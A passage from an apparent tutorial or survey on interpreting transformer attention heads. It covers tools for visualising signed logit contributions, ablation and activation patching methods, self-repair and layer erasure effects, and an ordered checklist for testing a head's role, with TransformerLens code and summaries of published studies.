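Captum's automatic scaling can also hide how large an outlier is. It sorts the values by absolute value and adds them up from the smallest, then sets the colour limit to the absolute value at which the sum reaches 98% of the total. This prevents a few outliers from washing out the map. But if 999 cells have an absolute value of 1 and one has an absolute value of 10, the limit is 1 and all thousand cells have full colour. In a map of contributions, the outlier may well be the interesting cell. Setting explicit colour limits in Matplotlib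 avoids this problem.

Captum's function for colouring text clips scores to the range from −1 to 1 instead of rescaling them, so −1.20 and −5 both get the strongest red. Dividing the scores by 1.20 before plotting avoids the clipping in this example. A positive contribution also looks a little stronger than a negative one of the same size, because the strongest green has a lightness of 50% and the strongest red 60%. Many colour-blind readers have trouble telling red and green apart. Blue and orange, the colours of BertViz's neuron view, work better.

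### Bars, coloured text and maps

Once the grid has identified a head, signed bars are the clearest way to show its contributions from a short text:

```
        lowers "John"           │ raises "John"
start                           │█ +0.07
John    ████████████████████████│ −1.20
Smith                           │████████ +0.40
total            ███████████████│ −0.73
```

Signed contributions are easier to compare as bar lengths from a common line than as shades, and a bar chart has room for the exact values. It also shows how the contributions add up to the total. With more than about 30 tokens, it makes sense to show only the largest positive and negative contributions and one bar for the sum of the rest, so that the bars still add up to the total.

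Coloured text suits longer prompts, because the words stay in their normal order. CircuitsVis has a function for this that takes one number per token:

```python
from circuitsvis.tokens import colored_tokens

colored_tokens(["start", "John", "Smith"], [0.07, -1.20, 0.40])
```

The numbers can come from one head or from a sum over several heads. In a sum, as in the cells of the grid, opposite contributions can cancel. If one head contributes 2 from "John" and another contributes −2, the word has no colour, although both heads have a strong effect. Checking a few heads separately helps avoid wrongly concluding that a word does not matter.

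For a view of several destinations at once, a signed map can go beside the attention map, with the same rows and columns. The attention map shows where the head reads, and the signed map shows the effect of each reading. The following code computes the signed map for one head, using the token that actually comes next as the target for each row:

```python
layer, head = 9, 9
ids = model.to_tokens(text)[0]
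scale = cache["ln_final.hook_scale"][:-1]
targets = model.W_U.T[ids[1:]] / scale                  # destination × entry

weights = cache["pattern", layer][head, :-1, :-1]
written = cache["v", layer][:-1, head] @ model.W_O[layer, head]
signed_map = weights * (targets @ written.T)            # destination × source
```

The code divides each row by its own normalisation scale so that all cells are in logits. It leaves out the last position, since no token follows it in the text.

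With these targets, a blue cell means that attending to the source token made the model more likely to predict the word that followed, relative to the average token. But each row has a different target, so a column does not show a source token's effect on any single word. To follow one word through the text, a reader can use that word as the target in every row.

A map can show whether a head copies or suppresses what it reads if the target for each cell is that cell's own source token, as in McDougall and colleagues' study of L10H7. In the example, the cells for "John" and "Smith" would then both be red, at −1.20 and −0.60. The cell for "Smith" is positive when "John" is the only target.

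### Contribution maps and token lists

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024), by researchers at Meta and two universities, describes a web interface that already places a contribution map beside the attention map. The interface opens with a diagram of the model's computation for one prediction, in which columns represent token positions and lines represent attention between them. The tool traces the computation backwards from the prediction and keeps only the blocks and attention lines whose importance exceeds a threshold. Clicking an attention line shows which head is most responsible for it, and selecting a head opens both maps.

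The tool runs the model once and saves the residual stream, the attention weights, the output of every head and the part of that output that comes from each source token, which is the vector $A_{ij} W_O v_j$ from the earlier calculations. Its contribution map measures the influence of each head and source token within the layer's whole attention block, and doesn't project these vectors onto the unembedding direction of a chosen token. The values in a row add up to the head's importance at that step, which is usually well below 1 because the block contains other heads. Tufanov and colleagues note that these maps can be sparser than attention maps, as one would expect for heads that attend mostly to a sink.

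Tufanov and colleagues take the measure from earlier work by Ferrando and Voita, and in their paper they don't give the formula or say whether a value can be negative. Either way, the value isn't measured in logits. A strong cell shows that the head moved a lot of information from a token, but not whether that token made a particular answer more likely.

A different panel shows the signed information. The tool projects the head's complete output onto the vocabulary and lists the tokens with the most positive results as promoted and those with the most negative results as suppressed. Among the three names in the example, "Mary" would come first with 0.47, followed by "John" with −0.73 and "Smith" with −1.13. This neatly solves the problem of the additional axis, because the user doesn't have to pick an output token in advance and may notice one they had not considered.

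The lists describe the head as a whole, so they do not show which source token is responsible for each effect. Here "John" and "Smith" each contribute −0.60 to the logit of "Smith", but the list would show only that "Smith" is suppressed. The highest entries may also be tokens that had no realistic chance of coming next. A sensible approach is to find an interesting token in the list and then compute how much each source token contributes to its logit.

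The tool can make the same lists for feed-forward blocks and individual neurons. In one of Tufanov and colleagues' examples, OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, has to fill in the year a war ended, given that it began in 1732. The feed-forward block in layer 10 promotes numbers above 32, so the end year comes after the start year. In another example, neurons in layer 5 suppress the token the model has just read.

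Users can choose whether the tool applies the final normalisation before projecting onto the vocabulary. Applying it is usually right for contributions. Tufanov and colleagues tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. It supports GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 without further setup, and users can add other models.

### How much of a logit cancels

A display that adds positive and negative contributions together can hide a great deal, because they cancel. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, measured how much is hidden in 18 models. Six were small models that Oskin trained, and the other 12 were public models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral.

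Oskin's components are smaller than heads. Each is either a single feed-forward unit or one channel of an attention head, meaning one entry of the head's weighted sum of values together with the vector that entry writes. The main model is the same size as GPT-2 Small, with 9,216 attention channels (64 per head) and 36,864 feed-forward units, or 46,080 components in total. Each cell in a layer-by-head grid combines a head's 64 channels, so the plot doesn't show any cancellation between them.

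For each prediction, Oskin calculated every component's signed contribution to the logit of the predicted token. Across the 18 models, the negative contributions had a median total size of seven times the net. The abstract describes this figure less carefully, as seven times the mass that carries the prediction, but the main text consistently compares it with the net. If the net is 10 logits, for example, the negative contributions total −70 and the positive ones 80. If the negative contributions were instead seven times the positive ones, as the abstract's wording could suggest, the same 80 logits of positive contributions would be combined with −560 of negative ones, giving a net of −480.

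In Oskin's main model the negative contributions were 20 times the net, so the positive ones were about 21 times the net. This makes the answer to a simple question, how many components account for 90% of a prediction, depend almost entirely on the definition of the whole:

| 90% of what? | Components needed |
|---|---|
| The net | 53 |
| All positive contributions | 11,974 |
| All contributions by absolute value | 23,971 |

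The figures are medians over 115 predictions, each with a probability of at least 0.3. Oskin argues that the net is the right choice and that most of the remaining activity is maintenance, such as carrying information between layers. However, the 53 components account for 90% of the net but only about 4% of all the positive contributions. The other positive contributions roughly cancel against the negative ones, but this alone does not show that they are unimportant.

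Oskin's removal tests give better support for the small count. Removing the components with the largest positive contributions often changed the prediction, and removing 128 of them nearly always did. Removing the same number at random changed at most 5% of predictions. The tests also show why ranking components by absolute value is a mistake. Oskin divided the drop in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits, so a higher score means the damage was more specific to that token. Removing 16 components scored 5.1 with the signed ranking and 2.9 with the absolute one, which also selects components that had been lowering the logit. A list of important heads should therefore separate those that raise the logit from those that lower it.

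A component can contribute negatively to a token without specifically suppressing it. Oskin compared pairs of places in a text where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. In at least 95% of the pairs, the net contribution to the losing word was still positive, and it lost because the winning word had more support. Oskin looked for components that specifically suppressed the losing word and found none, since the negative contributions to it were no different from those to any other token.

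This does not contradict the evidence for copy suppression, because the two studies examined different situations. L10H7 acts on words that have already appeared and that the model is about to repeat, and Oskin did not select the pairs for this condition. A red cell for L10H7 reflects a specific behaviour that McDougall and colleagues confirmed in several other ways. A red cell for a head without such evidence may be part of the general cancellation.

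A tool can show the cancellation by drawing two bars for each head, one for its positive contributions and one for its negative ones, with a mark at the net. The "John Smith" head would have bars of 0.47 and −1.20 and a mark at −0.73. A head with bars of 3.0 and −2.9 would stand out, whereas its cell in the grid would be nearly white.

Oskin also found that only components in the last few layers write the prediction onto vocabulary directions, so it does not build up there gradually through the model. A signed grid will therefore often have its strongest colours in those layers, as in the "Mary and John" example, where layers 9 to 11 dominate. Earlier heads with pale cells can still matter, as the S-inhibition heads do.

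The same finding limits what the promoted and suppressed tokens can show about heads in early and middle layers. The projections correctly describe a head's direct effect on the logits, but later layers may use its output for something else. Oskin tested this on links between components in different layers. When the earlier component's output was described in vocabulary terms, its correlation with what the later component read was −0.02. The correlation was 0.28 when Oskin described both in terms suited to the later component's layer.

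### Which quantity each tool draws

Most attention tools draw only weights or lengths, which cannot be negative. To display signed contributions to a chosen token, the user usually has to compute them first and pass them to a general plotting function.

| Tool or view | Quantity | Can show negative values | Uses a chosen output token |
|---|---|---|---|
| BertViz, head and model views | Attention weights | Not designed for them | No |
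| BertViz, neuron view | Entries of queries and keys, and their products | Yes, in orange | No |
| PySvelte AttentionMulti | Attention weights | Not documented in the README | No |
| CircuitsVis, attention views | Attention weights | Test the installed version | No |
| CircuitsVis, `colored_tokens` | Any number per token | Yes | If the user computes contributions |
| HeadVis from Transformer Circuits Thread | Attention patterns across many texts, with tokens coloured by largest weight | Not needed for weights | No |
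| AMICI | Attention weights, or weights multiplied by vector lengths | Not needed for lengths | No |
| LM Transparency Tool, contribution map | Influence within an attention block | Not stated in the paper | No |
| LM Transparency Tool, token lists | A component's output projected onto the vocabulary | Yes, as suppressed tokens | No, it ranks the whole vocabulary |
| Captum, heatmap | Any array of scores | Yes, with `sign="all"` | If the scores do |
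| Matplotlib | Any array | Yes, with limits centred on zero | If the user computes contributions |

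## Testing whether a head's contribution matters

The "John Smith" head contributes −0.73 to the logit of "John", but removing it could raise that logit by more or less than 0.73, or even lower it. Later components take their input from the same residual stream, so removing a head changes that input and may change their output.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, distinguish the direct effect of removing a component, in which everything else keeps its original output, from the total effect, in which later components can respond. The indirect effect is the part that comes through those later components. If the final normalisation stays fixed, the direct effect of deleting a head is its signed contribution with the sign reversed. The total effect also depends on what comes after the head. Suppose only one later component responds:

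| Later component | Its contribution with the head | Without the head | Total change in "John" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the head | 0 | 0 | +0.73 |
| Takes over the head's job | 0 | −0.50 | +0.23 |
| Erases part of the head's output | +0.50 | 0 | +0.23 |
| Uses the head's output to lower "John" further | −1.50 | 0 | +2.23 |

The second and third rows show the same total change, but in one row a later component starts working when the head is removed, and in the other a later component stops. Telling the two cases apart requires measuring the later component's contribution in both runs.

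### Removing a head

Ablation replaces a head's output during a run and lets the rest of the model continue. With the variables from the "Mary and John" example, this code replaces the output of one head at the last position:

```python
def run_with(layer, head, value):
    def replace(z, hook):
        z[0, -1, head] = value       # text × position × head × entry
        return z
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(
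        text, fwd_hooks=[(f"blocks.{layer}.attn.hook_z", replace)])
    return (logits[0, -1, mary] - logits[0, -1, john]).item()

same = run_with(9, 9, cache["z", 9][-1, 9])    # should change nothing
zeroed = run_with(9, 9, 0.0)
```

The first call puts the head's own output back, so it should return the original logit difference. This is an easy way to catch mistakes in the code.

The replacement has to happen before the output matrix is applied. After that, every entry of the attention block's output is a sum over all the heads, so zeroing entries 576 to 639 of GPT-2's 768 does not remove head 9. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) tested this mistake on a copying task in a model with 144 heads. The effects measured the wrong way and the right way had a correlation of 0.057, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

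The next choice is what to put in the head's place. Suppose the "John Smith" head contributes −0.20 to "John" on average over other texts, and +0.30 on one particular other text. The direct effects would be:

| Replacement | What it removes | Direct effect on "John" |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | The whole output | +0.73 |
| Average output over other texts | What is particular to this text | +0.53 |
| Output from one other text | The same, but it adds that text's information | +1.03 |
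| Output with equal attention to every token | The head's choice of where to read | +0.10 |

Zero ablation is the simplest form of ablation, but a head may write nearly the same vector on every text, and later components may depend on it. Removing that vector can disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the prompt. What zeroing a head removes also varies between libraries. In TransformerLens, it leaves the head's value bias in place by default.

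Mean ablation replaces a head's output with its average over a set of texts, so it keeps the part of the output that is constant across them. The result depends on which texts are used. With sentences like the "Mary and John" one, the ablation preserves everything those sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, and removes only what differs between them. With web text, it also removes the information that those sentences share.

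Resample ablation uses the head's output from another text. A single draw is noisy, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts.

*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) uses the last method in the table, which gives equal weight to every token the head can attend to. In the example, the three projections of 0.1, −6 and 4 average −0.63, close to the original −0.73. The test would find almost no effect, because this head lowers "John" by nearly the same amount when its attention weights are equal.

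### Activation patching

Activation patching takes the replacement value from a run on a comparison prompt. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts and three runs. The first run processes "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves its internal values. The second processes "The Colosseum is in" to get the normal answer, "Rome". The third repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces one internal value with the corresponding value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output moves towards "Paris", that value carries information that distinguishes the two prompts.

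For the name task, the second prompt can swap who gives the drink:

```python
other = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
_, other_cache = model.run_with_cache(other, remove_batch_dim=True)
patched = run_with(9, 9, other_cache["z", 9][-1, 9])
```

The two prompts have the same length and differ in one name, so each position in one prompt corresponds to the same position in the other. The method finds only components whose output differs between the prompts. A head that makes the model write a name, whichever name it is, would do the same in both runs and show no effect.

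The direction of the copy also matters. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce "Mary". Corrupting one of them in a run that works doesn't change the answer, because the other still supplies it. Copying one working head into a run that fails restores the answer. If the model needs both heads, corrupting one breaks the answer, and copying in only one doesn't restore it. Redundant heads are easy to miss with ablation because it only removes contributions.

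*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the technique, including causal tracing, interchange intervention and resample ablation, so papers that seem to use different methods may have run much the same test. Path patching extends the technique to the connections between components, changing the value only along chosen ones (*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). It can test, for example, whether the S-inhibition heads act through the name movers' queries.

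Patching and ablation can give different results for the same heads. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) ranks heads by their signed contributions to a logit difference, then tests the selected group separately by zeroing it and by inserting average outputs from contrasting prompts. According to the paper, inserted outputs can change the answer even when other components would have preserved it after zeroing. Successful patching also does not prove that the group could do the task alone, because the rest of the model is still running.

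### Attention scores against signed contributions

Retrieval heads fetch information from a long text. Wu and colleagues' 2025 method finds them by their attention weights. A head scores when its largest weight falls on a token in the passage with the answer and the model writes that same token next. The method suits answers that the model can copy word for word.

In July 2026, Gema and colleagues tested whether they could find these heads more reliably by using signed contributions. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark in which a model must answer a question from the meaning of one relevant statement hidden in a long text. The highest score under Wu and colleagues' method was 0.97 on a copying task but only 0.03 on NoLiMa.

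Gema and colleagues' method, LOCOS, adds up a head's contributions to the correct answer's logit from the tokens of the relevant statement, then subtracts the average contribution from the same number of tokens elsewhere. In their example, the statement's 12 tokens contribute 4.7 logits and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3, or 0.23 per 12 tokens, so the head's score for that answer token is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. The subtraction prevents a head from scoring well merely because it raises the answer's logit whichever tokens it attends to.

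They ranked the heads of six models (three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma-3, and OLMo-3.1-32B), disabled the top heads, and asked 800 new questions. The measure was ROUGE-L, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. For Qwen3-8B, which scored 0.401 with all its heads, the results were:

| How they ranked the heads | 5 heads disabled | 50 heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
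| Attention, scored on a copying task | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Attention, scored on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402. LOCOS brought the score close to zero in five of the six models, and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

The attention method also lacks the subtraction, so this comparison changes several things at once. Gema and colleagues therefore built a control that keeps the subtraction but uses attention weights in place of contributions. On Qwen3-8B, disabling the 50 heads this control ranked highest left a score of 0.148. About half of the gap between 0.292 and zero therefore disappears without signed contributions, and the other half needs them.

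LOCOS also did better than the control on Qwen3-32B and Gemma-3-12B, and about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the control did better. Disabling the 20 heads it chose reduced the score to 0.118, while disabling the 20 that LOCOS chose reduced it only to 0.369. Gema and colleagues tried correcting the contributions with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how later layers transform what a head writes. This closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but it made the choice of the first few heads worse. The control's advantage on this model remains unexplained. Signed scores were the more reliable choice overall, but attention weights alone did better than the headline comparison suggests.

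The disabling was also gentler than zero ablation. Gema and colleagues replaced each selected head's query with its average over 50 texts, so the head could no longer choose where to read according to the current token but still copied whatever it attended to. They describe the resulting attention as roughly uniform. That seems doubtful, because the keys still differ and an attention sink's key matches most queries, so many of these heads may have fallen back on the sink. (A passage about their code mentions setting the queries to zero, which would indeed make the attention uniform.)

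One objection is that the test is circular. LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them should lower it whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues responded by disabling the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they describe as heads that raise the answer's logit mostly from other parts of the text. The models did about as well as they did with random heads disabled. But a head also gets a negative score if it attends to the relevant statement and lowers the answer's logit, as a negative name mover would. Disabling such a head should not hurt performance, so the response would be stronger if it separated the two kinds.

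Other checks support the view that these heads are important for retrieval. With the LOCOS heads disabled, the models still recalled facts from training and did simple arithmetic nearly as well as normal. Five of the six models got worse at copying tasks, so the heads do more than help with questions about meaning. On two other long-text benchmarks, disabling the LOCOS heads caused the largest drop in six of the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong. On MuSiQue, however, disabling heads chosen by attention caused a larger drop in both Gemma models and in OLMo.

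Gema and colleagues also compared LOCOS with activation patching, which copies one head's activation at a time from a normal run into a run without the relevant statement. The two methods' top-ten lists shared two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. This is well above chance, since two random lists of ten from Qwen3-8B's 1,152 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. But the overlap is too small to treat a high LOCOS score as proof that a particular head matters. The researchers draw the same conclusion and present the top heads as important collectively. Patching takes about a hundred times as much compute, so LOCOS remains useful for choosing which heads to test.

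### Sign errors in mathematics

A study from November 2026 gives clearer examples of single heads whose contributions mislead. Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, collected solutions in which a model wrote a wrong plus or minus sign but did the rest of the arithmetic correctly. The tasks were determinants of four-by-four matrices and integration by parts. They replayed each solution up to the sign and measured its lead, the logit of the sign the model had written minus that of the other sign. Then they removed heads one at a time:

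| Head | Task | Direct contribution to the lead | Change in the lead after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, L36H33 | Determinants | +2.89 | −0.46, then +0.01 in a repeat |
| Phi-4, L36H33 | Integrals | +3.99 | −0.23, then −0.04 in a repeat |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, L77H44 | Determinants | +0.36 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H5 | Integrals | About 0 | −0.45 |
| Gemma-3-27B, L60H4 | Integrals | About 0 | +0.51 |

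The Phi-4 head had the largest direct contribution of any head or feed-forward block in the study, but removing it changed almost nothing. The two Gemma heads made no direct contribution to either sign, but removing each one moved the lead, in opposite directions, because later feed-forward blocks used their output. A grid of signed contributions would show the Phi-4 head in the strongest colour and the Gemma heads in white.

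Direct logit attribution ranked the Qwen head highest for pushing towards the wrong sign, but removing it changed the sign in none of 147 cases. The head contributed 0.36 logits, which could hardly overturn an average lead of 5.19. The change in the lead is therefore more informative than the number of sign changes. It was −0.17 logits, about half of what the direct contribution would predict.

The Gemma effects were about twice as large (−1.01 and +1.36) on the cases that Agarwal and colleagues used to choose the heads. Such estimates tend to shrink on new data, because the heads that look most extreme in a sample do so partly by chance.

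Removing several components together sometimes revealed effects that single removals missed. On Qwen's determinants, removing the strongest single feed-forward layer changed the lead by −0.46, and removing the five selected layers together changed it by −2.52. These tests removed only the part of each layer's output that lay along the direction separating plus from minus. For Llama-3.3-70B on integrals, the changes were −3.46 for one layer and −7.09 for five, out of a lead of 14.61. Removing five random layers changed the lead by an average of −0.29 across forty sets.

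Random sets of layers are an important comparison. In Phi-4, the selected layers lowered the lead on determinants by only 0.19, while random sets lowered it by 2.70. Without that comparison, the small drop might have looked like weak evidence that the selected layers wrote the sign.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried to change the sign by subtracting the minus direction from the selected layers. This flipped between 4% and 93% of new cases in which the model had wrongly written a minus, depending on the model and task, with the lowest rate in Phi-4. Yet when they measured the wrong sign's lead in the residual stream after each layer, it peaked in the last quarter of the network at least as often in Phi-4 as in any other model. Direct logit attribution did show a difference, spreading Phi-4's credit over about 15 late layers instead of a handful. The subtraction also made 95% of Llama's correct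 minus signs on determinants wrong, so the direction represents a minus sign rather than a mistake.

### How models compensate for a missing head

Researchers have known since 2022 that models can compensate for missing components. When Wang and colleagues removed the name movers from GPT-2 Small, other heads, which they called backup name movers, began to raise the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers also lowered it less.

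McGrath and colleagues found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model in 2023. They removed one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks that had been lowering the answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, causes models to develop backups. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the general explanation.

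Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended this to single heads and ordinary text. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the remaining 0.3 is self-repair. Many later heads in several model families showed some self-repair on average, but it was usually incomplete. It also varied so much between tokens that for some heads the direct contribution hardly predicted the effect of removal, and on some tokens the model did better without the head.

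Part of this repair comes from the final normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a scale that depends on its length. When removing a head shortens the stream, the scale shrinks and every remaining contribution grows. If the other components give a token a logit of 15, a 2% smaller scale adds about 0.3, which can hide the loss of a head that contributed 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimated this effect at roughly 30% of a head's direct contribution in many layers, but warned that the figure is imprecise.

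The type of ablation affects how much the normalisation hides a head's effect. On the tokens where one head in Pythia-160M contributed most, the normalisation scale shrank on every token with zero ablation, on 98.75% with mean ablation and on 90.66% with resample ablation. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation fixed during the test.

They also traced some of the repair to a few feed-forward neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and stopped when that output was removed. In Llama-7B, the most active of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's lost contribution in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts.

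*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) clarifies how much of the compensation comes from true backups. It removes the main heads first and then looks for heads that have become more important. In GPT-2 Small, a known backup name mover contributes 0.07 to the difference between the names in the normal model, but 0.21 after the name movers are removed. Even before their removal, it gives the correct name an attention weight of 0.29. The head would therefore have stood out on an attention map, although it is nearly white in a contribution grid.

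*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), by contrast, argues that much apparent repair is opposition already present in the intact model. On the name task, all seven heads that responded as the paper predicted were counterweights, which push against the answer in proportion to the support for it. Removing some of the support therefore weakens the opposition too, as in the third row of the table at the start. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found both kinds of response in Pythia-410M. As ten retrieval heads were removed one by one, backup heads contributed more and copy-suppression heads suppressed less, until almost none of the suppression remained.

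When ablating a head has little effect because of a counterweight, the head's net influence in the normal model is small. But when the effect is small because of a backup, the head does contribute in the normal model, and the backup replaces that contribution after the ablation.

### When later components erase a head's output

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a head writes stays in the residual stream until the end. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) gave a counterexample from GELU-4L, a four-layer model, in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. They measured how much of head L0H2's output remained in the stream after each layer. Nearly all of it remained until layer 2, where six of the eight heads together removed about 90.7% of it by writing vectors in the opposite direction.

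Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from their value inputs. With this change, 91% of L0H2's output remained after the layer's attention block, compared with 12% normally. The direct contributions of L0H2 and of the erasure also tended to cancel, with a correlation of −0.70.

Janiak and colleagues then looked for prompts on which L0H2 would appear important. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continued with "bottom". L0H2's contribution seemed to favour "bottom" over "top", but it barely changed when they replaced the head's input with input from 300 unrelated texts. The same happened on three other prompts, while the contributions of the heads that contributed most on those prompts changed a great deal. L0H2's output was nearly the same on any text, so its contribution was no evidence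 that it had used the content of the prompt to favour "bottom".

This was one head in one small model, but later work found that partial erasure is common. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the outputs of neighbouring layers over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's output tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The effect was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models, so it does not explain the Phi-4 head in the sign-error study.

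Patrawala and colleagues also scaled one layer's output up and down before the next layer read it. The larger they made it, the more strongly the next layer's output opposed it, mostly through the feed-forward blocks. When they removed the output completely, some layers instead produced output in the same direction as the one removed, which would look like self-repair in an ablation test.

The next layer almost completely cancelled any addition along some of the strongest directions in a layer's output, and increased the addition by about half along others. A head's direct contribution could therefore overstate or understate its effect, depending on the direction in which the head writes. The study measured whole layers, so it doesn't show how often this changes the ranking of individual heads.

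### An order of checks

The cheap tests come first here, because they reduce the number of heads that need the expensive ones.

1. Compute the head's signed contribution, and the exact direct effect if the contribution is large. This supports the statement that the head writes towards or against a given token on a given text.

2. Feed the head input from unrelated texts and compute its contribution again. If it hardly changes, as with L0H2, the head adds much the same amount everywhere and the contribution says little about the prompt. If it changes, one can say that what the head writes for this token depends on the text.

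3. Remove the head with mean or resample ablation, on prompts that played no part in choosing it, and compare the result with removing other heads in the same layer. A clear difference shows that the model's output depends on the head for prompts of this kind. Without one, all that follows is that the model can manage without the head.

4. If the effect is much smaller or larger than the contribution, compare the later components' contributions before and after the removal. A component that starts to contribute is a backup, and one that stops opposing is a counterweight. A head with no direct contribution but a clear effect works through later components, and path patching can identify which ones.

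5. Remove the candidate heads together, and compare them with random groups of the same size. If their effect is larger, one can say that the group matters, but not that each member does.

6. Patch the head's output between two prompts that differ in one respect. If the answer moves, the head carries information about that difference.

7. Repeat the removal on a task that should not need the head. Only if performance there holds up is it fair to name the head after the first task. In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, five heads passed the comparison with random heads on new data, but the evidence that they were specific to copying was not robust. Kniazev and Fijalkow's Sudoku heads did better, with a similar region of the board as the comparison.

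## Checking a head's role across many texts

A removal test shows what a head does on one kind of prompt, but the head may do something unrelated on other text. In GPT-2 Small, L10H2 copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and also helps to predict the random-looking characters at the end of Twitter picture links. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time on both kinds of prompt, and L10H2 had the largest effect on the loss in both cases. Someone who tested only the digit prompts could reasonably have called it a digit-copying head.

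The researchers also inspected all 144 heads of the model, looking at the ten sparse features each head contributed to most. A sparse feature is a direction in a model's activations that is active on few inputs and often has a nameable meaning. All ten features were closely related in only 14 heads, so about 90% of the heads seem to do at least two different things. This estimate depends on human judgement of a small sample of features, and the features of some heads may share a theme that the researchers missed.

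Two heads can also share a label but respond to different texts. L5H1 and L5H5 have almost the same induction score on repeated random tokens. When Kissane and colleagues varied how many tokens matched, L5H5 scored about 0.7 after a single matching token, while L5H1 scored below 0.3 and rose above 0.7 only with two or more. The usual test can't distinguish them because nearly all of its matches are long.

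Even on one task, the same head can respond to different information. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced what caused heads to attend where they did on prompts like the "Mary and John" sentence. The information reaching the heads depended strongly on the order of the names in GPT-2 Small, and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. When the researchers translated the task, the models reused many of the same heads, but the information those heads received was often specific to one language.

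### A joint map of queries and keys

Yeh and colleagues built AttentionViz to show a head's behaviour over many sentences in one picture. It plots every token's query and key vectors for a head as points in two or three dimensions, with queries in green and keys in pink. Each vector has 64 entries in BERT and GPT-2 Small, so the tool has to project it into fewer dimensions. Users can choose PCA, which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, or t-SNE or UMAP, which are designed to keep near neighbours together.

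Ideally, a query would lie close to the keys it matches best. Attention depends on dot products, though, and these need not agree with distances. Yeh and colleagues improve the agreement with two adjustments that leave every attention weight unchanged:

- They add the same vector to every key, chosen so that the keys and queries have the same centre. This raises all the scores at a given destination equally, and the softmax cancels the change.
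- They multiply all queries by a number $c$ and all keys by $1/c$, so the dot products stay the same. They choose $c$ to make distance follow the dot product as closely as possible, especially for nearby pairs.

The second adjustment matters most in GPT-2, where the key vectors were often much longer or shorter than the query vectors. After both adjustments, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product on Wikipedia sentences was −0.938 in BERT and −0.792 in GPT-2, where −1 would be a perfect match. The map is therefore a fair guide to the scores, although projecting 64-dimensional vectors into two or three dimensions adds distortion. One of the experts who tried the tool asked how to know whether to trust the shapes.

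The opening view shows all 144 heads as small plots, each based on 200 sentences. Clicking a plot enlarges it, and clicking a point opens a BertViz-style line drawing of its source sentence. In layer 3 of BERT, several heads form spirals. Colouring the points by position showed that tokens run from the outside of the spiral to the inside in sentence order, and the line drawings confirmed that these heads attend to the next token. Small clumps often indicated an even stricter dependence on position. In other heads, words with similar meanings were close together. Searching for a word highlights its occurrences in every head at once. A few tight clusters suggest that a head responds to meaning, while widely scattered results suggest that it responds to position.

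Most of the shapes formed by queries and keys stayed the same when Yeh and colleagues changed the dataset, but one appeared only with pairs of sentences from a test of logical entailment. In some later BERT heads, such as head 9 of layer 8, the queries and keys formed layered bands, and attention went mostly to the start, middle and end of the text. These heads may mark the boundary between the two sentences.

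A nearby query and key may also come from different sentences, in which case the head never compares them. Their closeness shows only that they would match well if they occurred in the same sentence, and another token could still receive most of the attention. The map leaves out value vectors.

### HeadVis

HeadVis, which Anthropic released in May 2026, lets the user see the individual texts. A program first runs the model over a dataset and saves each head's attention patterns and several summary measures. The head finder then plots every head as a point. The user chooses what the axes and colours represent, such as the layer, the entropy, or an induction score measured on ordinary text. Heads at the extremes often have a recognisable role, so they are good places to start.

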